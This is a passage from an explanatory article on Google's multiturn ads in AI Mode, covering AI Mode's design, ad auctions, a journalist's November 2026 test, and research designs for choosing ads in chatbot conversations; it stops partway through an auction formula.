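# Ads in follow-up questions in Google AI Mode

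## Google AI Mode and the ads sold in it

Google shows ads with its answers to follow-up questions in AI Mode, the part of Google Search that replies in written prose and lets the user keep asking questions. It announced the format for the United States on 28 October 2026 as "multiturn ads", where a turn is one question and its answer. In *Google AI Mode Multiturn Ads*, the search journalist Barry Schwartz (2026) reports that on 6 November he found sponsored products under the first answer and again under a follow-up, and more ads on the third and fourth follow-up queries.

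### How AI Mode works

Google AI Mode answers a search with a single piece of prose and links to supporting pages, rather than the ranked list of pages an ordinary search returns. It has its own tab beside Images, Videos and Shopping. Luis Rijo writes in *Explaining AI Mode* (2026), an entry on the advertising trade site PPC Land, that Google built it for long, comparative questions that used to take four or five separate searches.

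When a user asks a question, one of Google's Gemini language models writes a set of related searches and runs them at the same time, a process Google calls query fan-out. In Google's example, the question "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds" leads to searches on herbicides, on removing weeds without chemicals and on keeping them from coming back. Nick Fox, a Google senior vice president, has said that a single question can lead to anywhere from tens to thousands of searches. Google's ranking systems fetch pages for these searches, and the model uses those pages to write its answer instead of relying only on what it learned in training. This step is called grounding, or retrieval-augmented generation.

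Outsiders disagree about which store of pages the model uses. Experiments published by the agency DEJAN in May 2025 suggested that it uses FastSearch, an internal Google retrieval system that is faster than full Search but returns poorer results. Rijo adds that Google has not confirmed this.

A follow-up question keeps the context of earlier ones. In an example from Think with Google, the company's site for marketers, someone asks for a table comparing coffee brewing methods and then types "What's the best grind size for each method." To interpret "each method," the system has to carry the methods over from the first turn. Search advertising developed around the words a person types, but a follow-up may contain few words and depend heavily on earlier ones. AI Mode queries overall are long, though. Kanchwala's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* reports that they are about three times as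 long as traditional searches, a figure Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave in October 2026.

### AI Overviews and the route into AI Mode

An AI Overview is a short AI-written summary that can appear at the top of an ordinary results page without the user asking for it. According to *About ads and AI Overviews*, a Google help page for advertisers, Overviews appear when Google's systems determine that generated text can be especially helpful, generally on questions with no one right answer. *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google help text that contrasts the "quick snapshots" of AI Overviews with the "multi-turn conversations and comparisons" of AI Mode.

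AI Overviews used to be static, and a person who wanted to know more had to start a new search. In January 2026 Google connected them to AI Mode. Someone who presses "Show more" on an Overview can now type a follow-up question, which opens AI Mode and carries over the context of the original search, as The Keyword describes from Google's demonstration. The link worked only on mobile at first, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bad News* (2026). By July, Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, was describing AI Overviews and AI Mode as "one seamless Search experience". A person can therefore enter AI Mode without choosing its tab, and their first question there is already a follow-up.

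In the same remarks, Pichai said AI Mode had more than 1 billion monthly active users. AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*, from May 2026. An older figure for AI Mode, 75 million in February 2026, is much lower because it counts daily users, while a monthly count includes anyone who used the product even once that month. The audience for multiturn ads, which neither monthly count separates out, is smaller because it includes only people in the United States who ask at least one follow-up question about something an advertiser wants to sell.

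### How Google sells search ads

An advertiser sets up a campaign, which contains the ads, a budget and instructions about when the ads should run. The advertiser also sets a bid, the most it will pay for one click. It pays nothing when the ad is only shown. Each showing is an impression, and the click-through rate is the share of impressions that lead to a click.

Google holds an auction every time someone searches. Google explains in an older help page that its system first finds the ads whose keywords match the search and discards those that cannot run, such as ads aimed at another country or ads that break a policy. It then ranks the rest by a score called Ad Rank, and only ads with a high enough score may appear. Google runs a separate auction for each ad location, so the ads at the top of a results page are chosen separately from the ads elsewhere on it.

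The factors in Ad Rank include the bid and the quality of the ad and the page it leads to. The marketing agency WebFX lists expected click-through rate as one of the things Google considers when judging that quality. Google does not publish the full formula, but sellers of advertising tools usually simplify it to bid multiplied by quality. Under that simplified formula, the highest bidder can lose to a lower bidder with a better ad or page.

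Suppose two shops compete for one ad slot on a search for phone cases. This example uses invented numbers and treats expected click-through rate as the only measure of quality.

| | Shop A | Shop B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest bid per click | $4.00 | $3.00 |
| Expected click-through rate | 1% | 2% |
| Expected clicks per 1,000 impressions | 10 | 20 |
| Bid multiplied by expected clicks | $40 | $60 |

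Shop B wins with the lower bid because Google earns money only on clicks and expects twice as many from Shop B's ad. Shop B also pays less than its $3.00 bid, since the winner pays just enough to beat the Ad Rank of the advertiser below, according to *How does Google Ads work* by the software vendor Dotidot. Shop A's score is $40 per 1,000 impressions, and Shop B, with 20 clicks, beats that at a little over $2.00 a click. To take the slot back, Shop A would have to bid more than $6.00 or write an ad that more people click.

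In a real auction, Google also weighs the expected effect of extras such as a phone number or additional links. It sets a minimum ad quality for each position, so a slot can stay empty even when somebody has bid on it. It also considers the search terms, the person's location and device, the time of day, and the other ads and results on the page.

### Campaign types and match types

A Search campaign shows text ads to people who search. The advertiser traditionally supplies keywords, and a match type sets how closely a search must resemble a keyword before the ad can enter the auction. Broad match, the loosest setting, makes an ad eligible for searches related in meaning to the keyword, even if they share none of its words.

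In Shopping campaigns, Google matches products to searches using a feed instead of keywords. The feed is a structured file that the retailer uploads, listing its products with descriptions, prices and shipping terms. The ad appears as a product card with a picture, a price and the seller's name.

Advertisers have little control over where their ads appear in a Performance Max campaign. Google's systems place the ads across the company's products, including Search, YouTube and Gmail, according to the advertising-software company WordStream.

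AI Max is a setting within a Search campaign. It finds searches beyond the advertiser's keywords, partly through broad match and partly by using the advertiser's existing ads and web pages. It can also adapt an ad's headlines and descriptions, and send people who click to the page of the advertiser's site that seems most relevant. Google states that advertisers who switch it on typically get 14% more conversions (sales or other results the advertiser counts), or 14% more value from them, at a similar cost. That figure comes from Google's internal data and excludes retailers. Rijo cites an analysis by the firm Smarter Ecommerce of more than 250 retail campaigns, in which conversions from AI Max brought a 35% lower return on ad spending than conversions from traditional match types.

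These looser settings matter for AI search because the questions people ask there rarely look like keywords. Google's example is the search "why is my pool green and how do I clean it". Few sellers of pool vacuums would list that sentence as a keyword, but an AI Overview may well suggest vacuuming, which makes an ad for a pool vacuum relevant. Google therefore requires ads inside AI Overviews to use broad match or some form of matching without keywords, which is built into Shopping and Performance Max campaigns. Google (2025) set much the same rule for its first ad tests in AI Mode, which were open to Performance Max campaigns, Shopping campaigns and Search campaigns with broad match, including those using AI Max. Advertisers already running one of these did not have to build anything new.

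### From AI Overviews to AI Mode, 2024 to February 2026

Google put ads into AI Overviews before AI Mode. Heinzl (2024) reported in *Google begins wide rollout of ads in AI overview search results* that Google announced tests in May 2024 and began a wide rollout to mobile users in the United States on 3 October. At a demonstration for journalists, the search "how do I get a grass stain out of jeans?" produced cleaning instructions followed by ads for Tide and OxiClean. Google argued in *New ways for marketers to reach customers with AI Overviews and Lens* that shoppers no longer needed another search to find the stain remover. A spokesperson told reporters that Google would not share the ad revenue with publishers cited in the Overviews.

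On 21 May 2025 Google extended these ads to desktop computers in the United States and, in the same post, said it was starting to test ads in AI Mode. In the post's example, a person asks how to build a website for a small business with limited resources. AI Mode returns a step-by-step guide, and an ad for a website builder may appear below the answer or within it. The person can then ask about business ideas or a target audience, so the ad is part of a longer conversation, though it appears with the first answer.

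Sightings by people outside Google jumped in November 2025. Greg Sterling shared a screenshot of an ad on a query about HVAC (heating and air conditioning) repair and called it the first AI Mode ad Sterling had seen in the wild. Brodie Clark soon reproduced the result, according to Adegbola's *Google Ads begin surfacing inside AI Mode as tests expand*. 9to5Google (2025) thought the ads were reaching only a handful of users and saw no button for hiding them in the screenshots. In MediaPost's *Google Begins Displaying Ads In 'AI Mode'*, a Google spokesperson said the ads were part of a test already several months old. Marketing experts believed the number of ads was rising steadily. The screenshots are consistent with that but can't establish a rate.

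In the same month, the search-advertising analytics company Adthena checked 25,000 results pages and found ads in AI Overviews on 0.052% of them, according to PPC Land (2026). Such ads were still rare in that sample, appearing on about 13 pages, more than a year after the American rollout. Google expanded the ads to more countries the following month, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Ads In AI Overviews To More Countries* (2025) counted twelve countries on the new list, including India, Australia and Nigeria. Google's help page still rules out these ads in sensitive fields such as gambling, healthcare and politics.

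Google added a shopping ad format to AI Mode on 11 February 2026. It places retailers' products in the conversation under a "Sponsored" label. It followed a January pilot called Direct Offers, in which chosen retailers could show a discount to a shopper who seemed close to buying. To support the new format, Google cited research it had commissioned with 4,773 participants, which found AI Mode more helpful for shopping when users could easily compare brands and stores. This finding supports showing many products side by side, but it does not establish that they should be paid placements.

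More formats followed in May 2026, and ads on follow-up answers in October. By then, Dan Taylor, Google's vice president of global ads, had said that people in AI Mode go back and forth for longer than in ordinary search, and that an ad shown too early can feel "intrusive" and create "a trust problem", according to PPC Land. Holding ads back until a later turn would be one way to address this. The session Schwartz recorded in November had an ad under the first answer as well as later ads.

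## The October announcement and the November test

Google announced multiturn ads on 28 October 2026 in a blog post by Shashi Thakur, its vice president in charge of search ads. The post, headlined "Ads in AI Mode expand to new markets", had fewer than 200 words, and most of it was about other countries. Barry Schwartz tested the format nine days later.

### What Google announced

Google was extending ads in AI Mode from the United States to ten more countries: Australia, Canada, India, Kenya, Malaysia, New Zealand, Nigeria, Pakistan, the Philippines and Singapore. *Advertisers in 10 more countries can't opt out* (Rijo, 2026) quotes most of the post. Thakur argued that AI helps Google understand longer, more conversational searches and connect people with businesses that fit their needs. Thakur also cited Google's own research, including a claim that people click sponsored and unpaid items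 in AI Mode's product lists at similar rates.

Near the end, Thakur announced ads on follow-up questions in one sentence, writing "we are launching multiturn ads in the U.S." This implies that Google had not allowed such ads before. Thakur gave no figures for how many people would see the ads or how often.

People in Canada and India can now see ads with AI Mode answers, but Google announced ads on follow-up answers only for the United States.

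According to Google's help page for advertisers, which Schwartz quotes, ads can appear when a search or conversation has "commercial relevance", and can appear "across follow-up questions in AI Mode". Neither the post nor the help page gives a maximum number of ads per conversation or a turn after which they stop. It is also unclear from Google's wording whether an ad counts as multiturn if it appears on the first AI Mode answer after someone enters AI Mode by typing a follow-up under an AI Overview.

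*Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) gives an example of how the format might work. A person searches for a laptop, then asks AI Mode to narrow the options to models under $1,000, and sees ads with both answers. The example is Sood's, not Google's, but it shows why an advertiser might value the later turn, since the shopper has by then given a budget.

### The countries and the fourth-quarter plan

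Rijo points out that Google had already put ads into AI Overviews in the same ten countries, plus Indonesia, on 19 December 2025. Search Engine Roundtable counted twelve countries on the December list rather than eleven, probably because it included the United States. Google disclosed the December change by updating a help page, without a blog post.

The ads in the new countries are in English, according to *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode To 10+ Countries, Adds Multiturn Ads* (Osmundson, 2026). English is an official or widely used language in all ten, which may explain why Google started there. Thakur wrote that Google planned to add more places in the fourth quarter of 2026, "including Brazil, Mexico, and the United Kingdom". In Brazil and Mexico, Google will have to match ads to conversations in Portuguese and Spanish, or reach only the few people there who search in English.

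The October expansion brought the number of countries with AI Mode ads to eleven, including the United States, and the fourth-quarter plan would raise it to at least fourteen. AI Mode had reached more than 200 countries and territories a year earlier, so most places with AI Mode still have no ads in it.

By early December, there were no reports that the ads had started in Brazil, Mexico or the United Kingdom. This is weak evidence of a delay, because the quarter runs until 31 December and Google has expanded ads before without announcing it.

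### The first turn: which foldable phone to buy

Schwartz ran the test on the afternoon of Friday 6 November and published it the following Monday, with a full-length screenshot of two turns and a short screen recording. *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question* (Rijo, 2026) describes the screenshot in detail. The screenshot shows AI Mode on a desktop computer with a "Sign in" button in the corner, so Schwartz was not signed in to a Google account. Google could not use data from a signed-in account to choose the ads, but it could still have used other information, such as location.

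The opening question was which foldable phone to get. AI Mode listed five phones under the heading "The Top Foldable Phones", followed by a comparison table. A sponsored unit below the answer showed four product cards, three from Samsung and one from Motorola. The table below compares the recommended phones with the advertised ones.

| Phone | Price in AI Mode's list | Price on a sponsored card |
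| --- | --- | --- |
| Samsung Galaxy Z Fold 8 | $1,599.99, down from $1,900 | $1,599.99 (256 GB) and $2,199.99 (1 TB) |
| Apple iPhone Duo | $1,999.00 | No card |
| Google Pixel 11 Pro Fold | $1,649.00, down from $1,899 | No card |
| Samsung Galaxy Z Flip 8 | $33.34 a month for 36 months | No card |
| Motorola Razr Fold | $1,899.99 | No card |
| Samsung Galaxy Z Fold 8 Ultra | Not listed | $2,099.99 |
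| Motorola Razr+ 2025 | Not listed | $599.99, down from $999.99 |

Only one of the five recommended phones, the Galaxy Z Fold 8, also appeared as an ad. It took up two of the four ad cards, in different colors and storage sizes. The other two cards were for phones that were not among the five. The 256 GB Fold 8 cost the same in the ad as in the answer.

The ads covered a wider range of prices than the answer did. The cheapest phone in the answer was the Galaxy Z Flip 8, whose monthly payments add up to about $1,200. One ad showed the Motorola Razr+ for half that, so a shopper on a small budget could have learned from it that a $600 foldable existed. The ads also included the two most expensive phones on the page. The cards carried review scores, but these were little help in choosing among the Samsung phones, since all three had 4.9 stars and "9k+" reviews.

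The iPhone Duo might have had no ad because Apple was not bidding on such searches, because its bid was too low, or because Google's systems ranked its ad below the others. The same is true of Google's own Pixel. A screenshot shows which ads won the available places but not which advertisers competed for them, so the missing cards should not be read as a judgment about quality.

### The second turn: whether the iPhone Duo needs a case

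AI Mode's first answer included questions for the user, such as whether they had an iPhone or an Android phone. Schwartz replied, "i love iphones, does the duo need a case?"

The iPhone Duo, Apple's foldable phone, was on sale by 23 October. On that day the Apple news site 9to5Mac published *iPhone Duo accessories* (Christoffel, 2026), which recommends add-ons for people who bought the phone on launch day. The phone was therefore only about two weeks old at the time of the test.

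AI Mode answered that a case was "highly recommended" and listed two of Apple's own, the iPhone Duo Case at $79 and the Folio with Kickstand at $129. Apple did introduce both in September, a two-part case and a folio with a built-in kickstand, according to GadgetBond's *iPhone Duo has its own tablet-like accessories* (2026). The answer also mentioned dbrand and Spigen as makers of rugged cases.

A second sponsored unit followed, a carousel of four cases. The first was a blue vegan leather case with a kickstand, sold by Vyrloom for $45.99. It cost $33 less than Apple's standard case and $83 less than Apple's folio, which is the closer match because it also has a kickstand. Price is the most obvious reason to consider the Vyrloom case, but AI Mode's answer did not mention the brand or assess the case.

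The subject of the ads had changed along with the conversation. None of the four cards under the first answer was for the phone Schwartz turned out to prefer. The follow-up gave Google another chance to show a relevant ad, and it showed one for an accessory instead of another phone. The follow-up is worth much more to an accessory maker than the first question, because few people who are still deciding which foldable to buy want a case for a particular model.

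### How deep in the conversation the ads appeared

Schwartz then tried more queries and writes that ads appeared "in the third and fourth follow-up queries." The post covers this in one sentence and doesn't include the wording of those queries or the products in the ads.

If the sentence is literal, the third and fourth follow-ups are turns 4 and 5, because the opening question is turn 1. But Schwartz may have counted from the opening question, which would make them turns 3 and 4. The headline of Rijo's article puts the deepest ad at the fourth follow-up question, while the caption under its main image puts it at the fourth question, one turn earlier.

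| Reading of Schwartz's sentence | Turns with an ad | Turn not accounted for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third and fourth follow-ups | 1, 2, 4 and 5 | 3 |
| Third and fourth questions | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | None |

The second reading seems somewhat more likely. Schwartz had just described the first query and the follow-up, so "more queries" would naturally begin with the third question. On the literal reading, his account skips the second follow-up. Still, people write loosely about such things, and Schwartz's wording supports the literal reading.

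Under both readings of the sentence, an ad appeared on turn 4. Whether one appeared on a later turn depends on which reading is correct, so turn 4 is a safer claim than the one in Rijo's headline.

### How much one session can establish

The evidence for the first two turns is good. Schwartz, a named journalist, published a screenshot and a recording, and the result fits what Google had said it was launching. This one clear example is enough to prove that Google shows ads on follow-up answers and that an ad on one turn does not rule out another on the next. The evidence for the deeper turns is weaker because it comes only from Schwartz's own account, though there is no particular reason to doubt it.

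Later coverage added little independent support. On 19 November the aggregator PPC News Feed described the ads as "fully operational in the U.S.", but Rijo notes that it was repeating Schwartz's report. Schwartz had written only that the ads "seem live". Rijo's own article, published three days later, analyzes the same screenshot. By early December the trade press had published no other first-hand account of ads on follow-up answers, although users may have posted examples on social media.

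*Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows* (Rijo, 2026) describes another sighting of AI Mode ads that month, with four paid placements in a single answer. Putting more ads in one answer and putting ads on more answers both increase the number of ads a person may see in a conversation, but Google uses "multiturn ads" to mean only the second. The number of ads also depends on what is counted. Schwartz's first two turns could fairly be described as having two ads, counting sponsored units, or eight, counting product cards.

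None of this shows how often ads appear on follow-up answers. Schwartz chose a shopping question, where Google would expect ads to be relevant, and does not mention how many other conversations produced no ads. If follow-up ads appeared in only 5% of conversations about phones, a tester who tried 20 would still have a 64% chance of seeing at least one ad, and the published screenshot would look the same as if ads appeared every time.

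To estimate how often ads appear, someone would need to record the conversations without ads too, as Adthena did with results pages when it measured ads in AI Overviews. AI Mode is harder to sample because each follow-up tends to depend on the previous answer. Two testers who start with the same question may be discussing different products by the third turn. Researchers could avoid this problem by writing the follow-ups in advance, running the same script many times and noting at each turn whether an ad appeared. They would also need scripts on subjects with little to sell, since a sample of only shopping questions would overstate how common the ads are in AI Mode overall.

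## How an ad is chosen for a follow-up answer

Google has only partly explained how it chooses an ad for a follow-up answer. Its fullest description is the help page on AI Overviews, which covers one search and one answer. That page, Google's brief guidance on AI Mode, and remarks by its executives suggest five steps: Google decides whether a turn calls for an ad, works out what the person may want to buy, finds matching ads, runs an auction, and shows the winning ads or none. The order is inferred from these sources, and Google may combine some of the steps.

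Researchers elsewhere have described systems for the same task. *AdsWorldEngine* (Zuo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents one that Microsoft has run in its Copilot assistant. *LERA* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) and *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (Han and Dai, 2026) propose auctions for chatbots. The three papers show how engineers could build each step, but none describes Google's system.

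### Whether the turn calls for an ad

According to Google's help page, ads can appear with an AI Overview if Google detects commercial intent (a sign that the person may want to buy something) and has good ads that are relevant to the search. An ad inside the Overview must also be relevant to the Overview's text.

Google accepts that the question in its green pool example may not be directly commercial, but the Overview may suggest vacuuming. Google therefore finds commercial intent in the question and its own answer together. If the answer had suggested only testing the water, an ad for a test kit would have made more sense.

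That page does not cover follow-ups. Each follow-up in AI Mode gets a new answer, so Google presumably repeats the check every time. The phrase "a search or conversation" in the newer guidance that Schwartz quotes could allow an ad on a question that is not commercial by itself. For example, someone comparing laptops might ask what a refresh rate is. It is unclear whether the technical question or the conversation about buying a laptop would determine if an ad appears.

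Microsoft's system handles this step with what Zuo and colleagues call the Opportunity Gate. It takes in the latest question, the earlier turns and the assistant's new answer. Fixed rules block ads for policy or privacy reasons, and a language model assesses whether an ad would help. The model should approve an ad when the person is planning a purchase or the assistant has named concrete options. It should reject one when the subject is sensitive, the person only wants information, or an ad would disrupt the conversation.

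In one example, someone choosing a concealer asks, "Which shade fits me?" The assistant explains how to judge skin undertone and asks for more details. Human annotators decided against an ad because the person wanted advice that the assistant could give by itself. GPT-5, prompted to make the same judgment, approved an ad on the grounds that the person would probably need to buy a concealer. This reasoning resembles Google's in the pool example, where a request for help also implied a purchase. A company that shows ads whenever a question implies a purchase will show many more of them than one that leaves them out when the assistant can help by itself.

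It is not always clear why the annotators allowed or ruled out ads. They also ruled out ads for someone who had asked for a family camping resort near Newton, Massachusetts, even though the assistant had recommended specific campgrounds. Microsoft's team had GPT-5 write a justification for every label, and in this case GPT-5 wrote that the label was incorrect. The team removed such examples, which left 27,000 of the original 30,000 conversations. This made the training data more consistent but probably removed some of the hardest cases.

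The team trained the gate partly on these written justifications and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a numerical reward for each decision:

| | Gate shows an ad | Gate shows no ad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annotators approved an ad | +1 | −1 |
| Annotators rejected an ad | −2 | +1 |

Under these rewards, the gate should show an ad only if the probability p that the annotators would approve is above 0.6. Showing an ad has an expected reward of p − 2(1 − p), or 3p − 2, while showing none has an expected reward of 1 − 2p. If the penalty for both mistakes were one point, the threshold would be 0.5.

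The usual form of GRPO, the training method, would have undone some of this. It compares several attempts at the same example and divides the differences in reward by their spread. The right and wrong decisions are three points apart in conversations where the annotators rejected an ad, and two points apart where they approved one. Dividing by the spread makes these gaps equal, so Microsoft's team left that step out. An unwanted ad then affects training one and a half times as much as a missed opportunity, if the same share of attempts goes wrong.

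The finished gate had a 39% lower false positive rate than GPT-5, meaning that it approved ads in fewer of the conversations where annotators had rejected them. It found the same share of suitable conversations as GPT-5. An intermediate version, trained without reinforcement learning, cut false positives by 75% but found 17% fewer suitable conversations. These changes are all relative, so a 39% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to about 6%, or from 50% to about 30%. The second would still leave many unwanted ads.

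### Early and late turns

The remark by Google's Dan Taylor about ads shown too early suggests that Google sees a downside to showing an ad before it understands what the person is trying to do. But PPC Land quotes only the words "intrusive" and "a trust problem" and paraphrases the rest, so the remark is not enough to establish a rule.

Google could act on this by blocking ads on the first turn or two, or by requiring stronger evidence of commercial intent early in a conversation. The ads under Schwartz's opening question suggest there is no fixed ban on first-turn ads. They fit the second approach well, since someone who asks which phone to get has already shown interest in buying one. "Too early" probably refers to how far along someone is in making a decision. The number of turns is a poor measure of that, because one person may open by asking for the cheapest 55-inch television while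 another asks six questions about how televisions work.

Before October 2026, Google seems to have allowed ads only with the first answer in AI Mode. If it judged an ad premature there, it could not show one later in the same conversation. Multiturn ads let Google wait for a better moment, but they also let it show ads at every moment that passes the check. Taylor's remark is a reason to wait, but no public evidence shows how often Google does.

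### What the person may want to buy

Once a turn passes the check, Google still has to match it to a product, and it has said that it uses the conversation to do this. *Google expands ad placements in AI Mode results* (Oboh, 2025) reports that Google gave advertisers documents titled "Ads in AI Mode" in August 2025. Google told advertisers that targeting would draw on the entire conversation, including the generated answers. Taylor told Digiday that an understanding of earlier queries "can also inform the advertising experience." Vidhya Srinivasan, who runs Google's advertising business, said in February 2026 that Google uses its Gemini models "for all the intent matching", PPC Land reports. Srinivasan added that a conversation gives more context about how close someone is to buying.

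Google has said that conversation history affects which ad is chosen for a follow-up answer, but it has not explained how much weight earlier turns get or what happens to that history when the person changes the subject.

In Microsoft's system, a language model called the Orchestrator runs once a turn passes the gate. In an example from Zuo and colleagues, someone asks for beach holidays at Christmas, somewhere warmer than 28°C, with a direct flight from Heathrow of no more than 12 hours. The assistant's suggestions include the Caribbean, and the person replies, "Anything not in the Caribbean."

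The Orchestrator treats the reply as a change to the earlier request. It keeps the conditions about dates, temperature and flights, and adds the new exclusion. It leaves out luxury and family resorts, which the assistant had mentioned but the person had not asked for. It then writes three searches for ads, covering Christmas beach holidays in the Indian Ocean, the Middle East and Africa with direct flights from London. An ad system that used only the words of the reply would have little information, and might even return Caribbean holidays because of the place name.

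Separating what the person asked for from what the assistant suggested is hard, because the assistant's answer can also be useful evidence of what the person needs. In the pool example, the answer shows that the person needs a vacuum. But in the holiday example, treating the assistant's mention of luxury resorts as a requirement would have narrowed the ads for no good reason.

The assistant's own questions can also help in choosing an ad. In another of Microsoft's examples, the assistant compares two 2026 cars, the Honda Pilot and the Toyota Grand Highlander, and offers to go into more detail. The person types "Yes please do". The reply names no product, but as a response to the offer it indicates continued interest in both cars. AI Mode also asks questions at the end of some answers, and the replies may give Google a brand, a budget or a purpose that the person would not otherwise have typed.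 Oboh notes that the search company Perplexity tested sponsored follow-up questions, where the suggested question was itself the ad. Google's multiturn ads accompany the answers instead.

### Personal data from other Google services

Google can also draw on information from outside the conversation. The Personal Intelligence feature lets Search and Gemini use a person's Gmail and Photos to tailor answers. Adults signed in to a personal Google Account can turn it on. By 28 October 2026, Schwartz had reported that Google recently launched ads in AI Mode with Personal Intelligence.

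Google's privacy policy used to rule out personalized ads based on content from Drive, Gmail or Photos. The new version, in effect since 16 October, makes an exception for people who let other Google products with personalized ads use their data from those apps, as Ghedin (2026) points out in *Blink and you missed it*.

*The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (2026), by the Taiwan-based community anoni.net, sets out how Google describes the change. In Google's example, someone asks Search about a recent hotel booking, and Search uses details from an email to suggest things to do nearby. If the person then asked where to eat, an ad for a restaurant in that city could be relevant even though they never typed the city's name. The restaurant ad is an inference from two things Google does describe, ads on follow-up questions and the use of connected data to personalize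 ads.

Google says that connecting apps is optional and that it does not base ads directly on a person's inbox or photo library. But a Google help page says that Search may use summaries, excerpts and inferences from emails and photos to personalize results, and adds, "That same info may be used to show you ads". An ad system might therefore receive the fact that the person will be in Lisbon in May without ever processing the hotel's confirmation email. Google also says that advertisers get no access to the inbox or photos, and that it does not personalize ads using sensitive categories such as health or religion.

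How much this affects follow-up ads depends partly on how many people connect their apps. Google has been using a "Supercharge Search" pop-up in AI Mode to encourage people to do so, as Schwartz (2026) found in early November in *Google Pushing AI Mode Users To Add Personal Intelligence*. People can disconnect the apps later, but Sood (2026) warns in *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos* that data already saved may remain in their Search history.

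### Finding ads that match

Google's preference for broad match and keywordless campaigns limits which ads it can consider at this point. In September 2026, it also began testing narrower keyword settings. *Google tests traditional Search campaigns in AI Mode* (Adegbola, 2026) reports that the test covers exact match, which limits an ad to searches with the same meaning as its keyword, and phrase match, which is somewhat looser. Google uses these settings when a person's intent is clear and direct.

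Follow-ups can be hard to match to keywords. "Show me cheaper ones" does not match the keyword "running shoes", even if the whole conversation has been about running shoes. Google could solve this by rewriting the follow-up as a complete search before looking for ads, much as Microsoft's Orchestrator does, but it has not confirmed that it does this. If it does, advertisers would be competing for a search that Google wrote.

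The wording of the rewritten search affects how relevant the ads are. In the example with the two cars, an early version of the Orchestrator wrote two searches that both asked for comparisons and reviews. These searches described the person's request accurately, but Microsoft's ad retrieval tool looks for products, so it returned poor matches. After reinforcement learning, the Orchestrator wrote one search for each car and got more relevant ads.

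The rewards for that training came from an Evaluator, which scores ads but doesn't help choose them while someone is using Copilot. It uses a trained model to judge whether each of the three selected ads helps with the task in the conversation. It also compares the ads in pairs and penalizes near-duplicates. Microsoft's team alternated between training the Orchestrator on these scores and using them to improve a tool that ranks ads for each search.

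Training that tool only on relevance also made its results more varied. At first, generic ads ranked highly for several different searches, so the results overlapped. The first update raised the gain in variety over Microsoft's existing system from 29% to 54%, because fewer ads turned up for searches they did not fit well. After three rounds, relevance was 82% higher than in the existing system and variety was 63% higher. However, the same Evaluator supplied the training rewards and the final scores, so part of the gain may come from fitting the tool to the Evaluator's scoring.

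LERA, the design by Sun and colleagues, uses less computation at this stage. A language model turns the question into a few keywords. The system then measures how close their meaning is to each advertiser's description by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of text. It multiplies this similarity by the advertiser's bid and shortlists the advertisers with the highest scores.

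Embeddings are fast but handle exclusions badly. The researchers tested ad selection with 100 invented advertisers. When a question ruled a product out, methods that used only embeddings chose the right ad 53% to 54% of the time, while a small language model that scored every advertiser reached 73%. People often use follow-ups to reject something, as in the holiday example, so this weakness would matter more in a conversation than in a single search. LERA uses embeddings only to make the shortlist, and a language model then makes the final choice. Having the language model score every advertiser would be slow.

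The wording of the ad can also change to fit the person's question. In Conversational Discovery ads, one of the formats Google announced in May 2026, Gemini writes ad text for a particular search. Google's example is someone who wants their home to smell like a spa or a rainy forest. The ad would emphasize the product features that matter for that request, so the same product could have different ads on different turns.

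### The auction

According to Google's help page, an ad inside an AI Overview must win the auction and fit both the question and the answer. Ads above or below an Overview are chosen using the "existing auction ranking system and signals". The page gives these rules for AI Overviews, but they probably apply to AI Mode too, since Google sells ads in both through the same campaigns. Google probably also holds a new auction for each follow-up, as it does for each ordinary search, because the products that suit one answer may not suit the next.

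Sun and colleagues designed their auction for a somewhat different product, in which the chatbot works an ad into the text of its answer. The language model receives the question, the shortlisted ads and the option of showing no ad, and gives each option a relevance score so that the scores add up to one. The system multiplies each ad's score by the advertiser's bid, and the no-ad option's score by a fixed bid of 1, then chooses the option with the highest result.

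Suppose someone asks whether a phone needs a case, and the shortlist contains a case seller and a phone seller. The numbers are invented.

| | Case seller | Phone seller | No ad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance score | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Bid per click | $2.00 | $3.00 | $1.00 (fixed) |
| Relevance multiplied by bid | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The case seller wins. It had to beat the result of 0.40 for no ad, and with a relevance of 0.50, any bid above $0.80 would have been enough. It therefore pays $0.80 per click, unless it needed a higher bid to reach the shortlist, in which case it pays that higher amount. The phone seller would have had to bid more than $4.00 to beat the no-ad option and more than $10.00 to beat the case seller.

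An advertiser has no reason to bid less than a click is worth to it, because a lower bid might lose the ad slot but would not reduce the price the advertiser pays if it wins. Sun and colleagues prove this assuming, among other things, that the advertiser's estimate of a click's value is correct on average across the answers the chatbot might write. That assumption seems less safe in a long conversation, where the advertiser cannot know what the chatbot will say about its product.

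To place several ads, LERA repeats the selection for each new part of the text. The formal version divides one long answer into segments and bases each selection on the original question and everything written so far. Sun and colleagues propose the same method for the turns of a dialogue. Because the language model receives the earlier text, including its ads, it can give a repeated ad a lower score. But each selection is made separately, with no limit on the total, so a conversation of ten turns could have ten ads if an ad beat the no-ad option every time.

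### Showing an ad or nothing

The fixed bid of 1 makes LERA's no-ad option somewhat arbitrary. If every advertiser bid ten times as much, ads would appear far more often without becoming any more relevant. Han and Dai try to give the minimum a better basis by including the value of the ordinary answer in the objective of the auction. Their measure of total value is

Σ qᵢ · ctrᵢ · vᵢ + q₀ · f(q₀)

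The sum on the left is over each ad i, where qᵢ is the ad's relevance, ctrᵢ is its expected click-through rate, and vᵢ is what a click is worth to the advertiser. On the right, q₀ is the relevance of the unpaid content, and f converts that relevance into a value.

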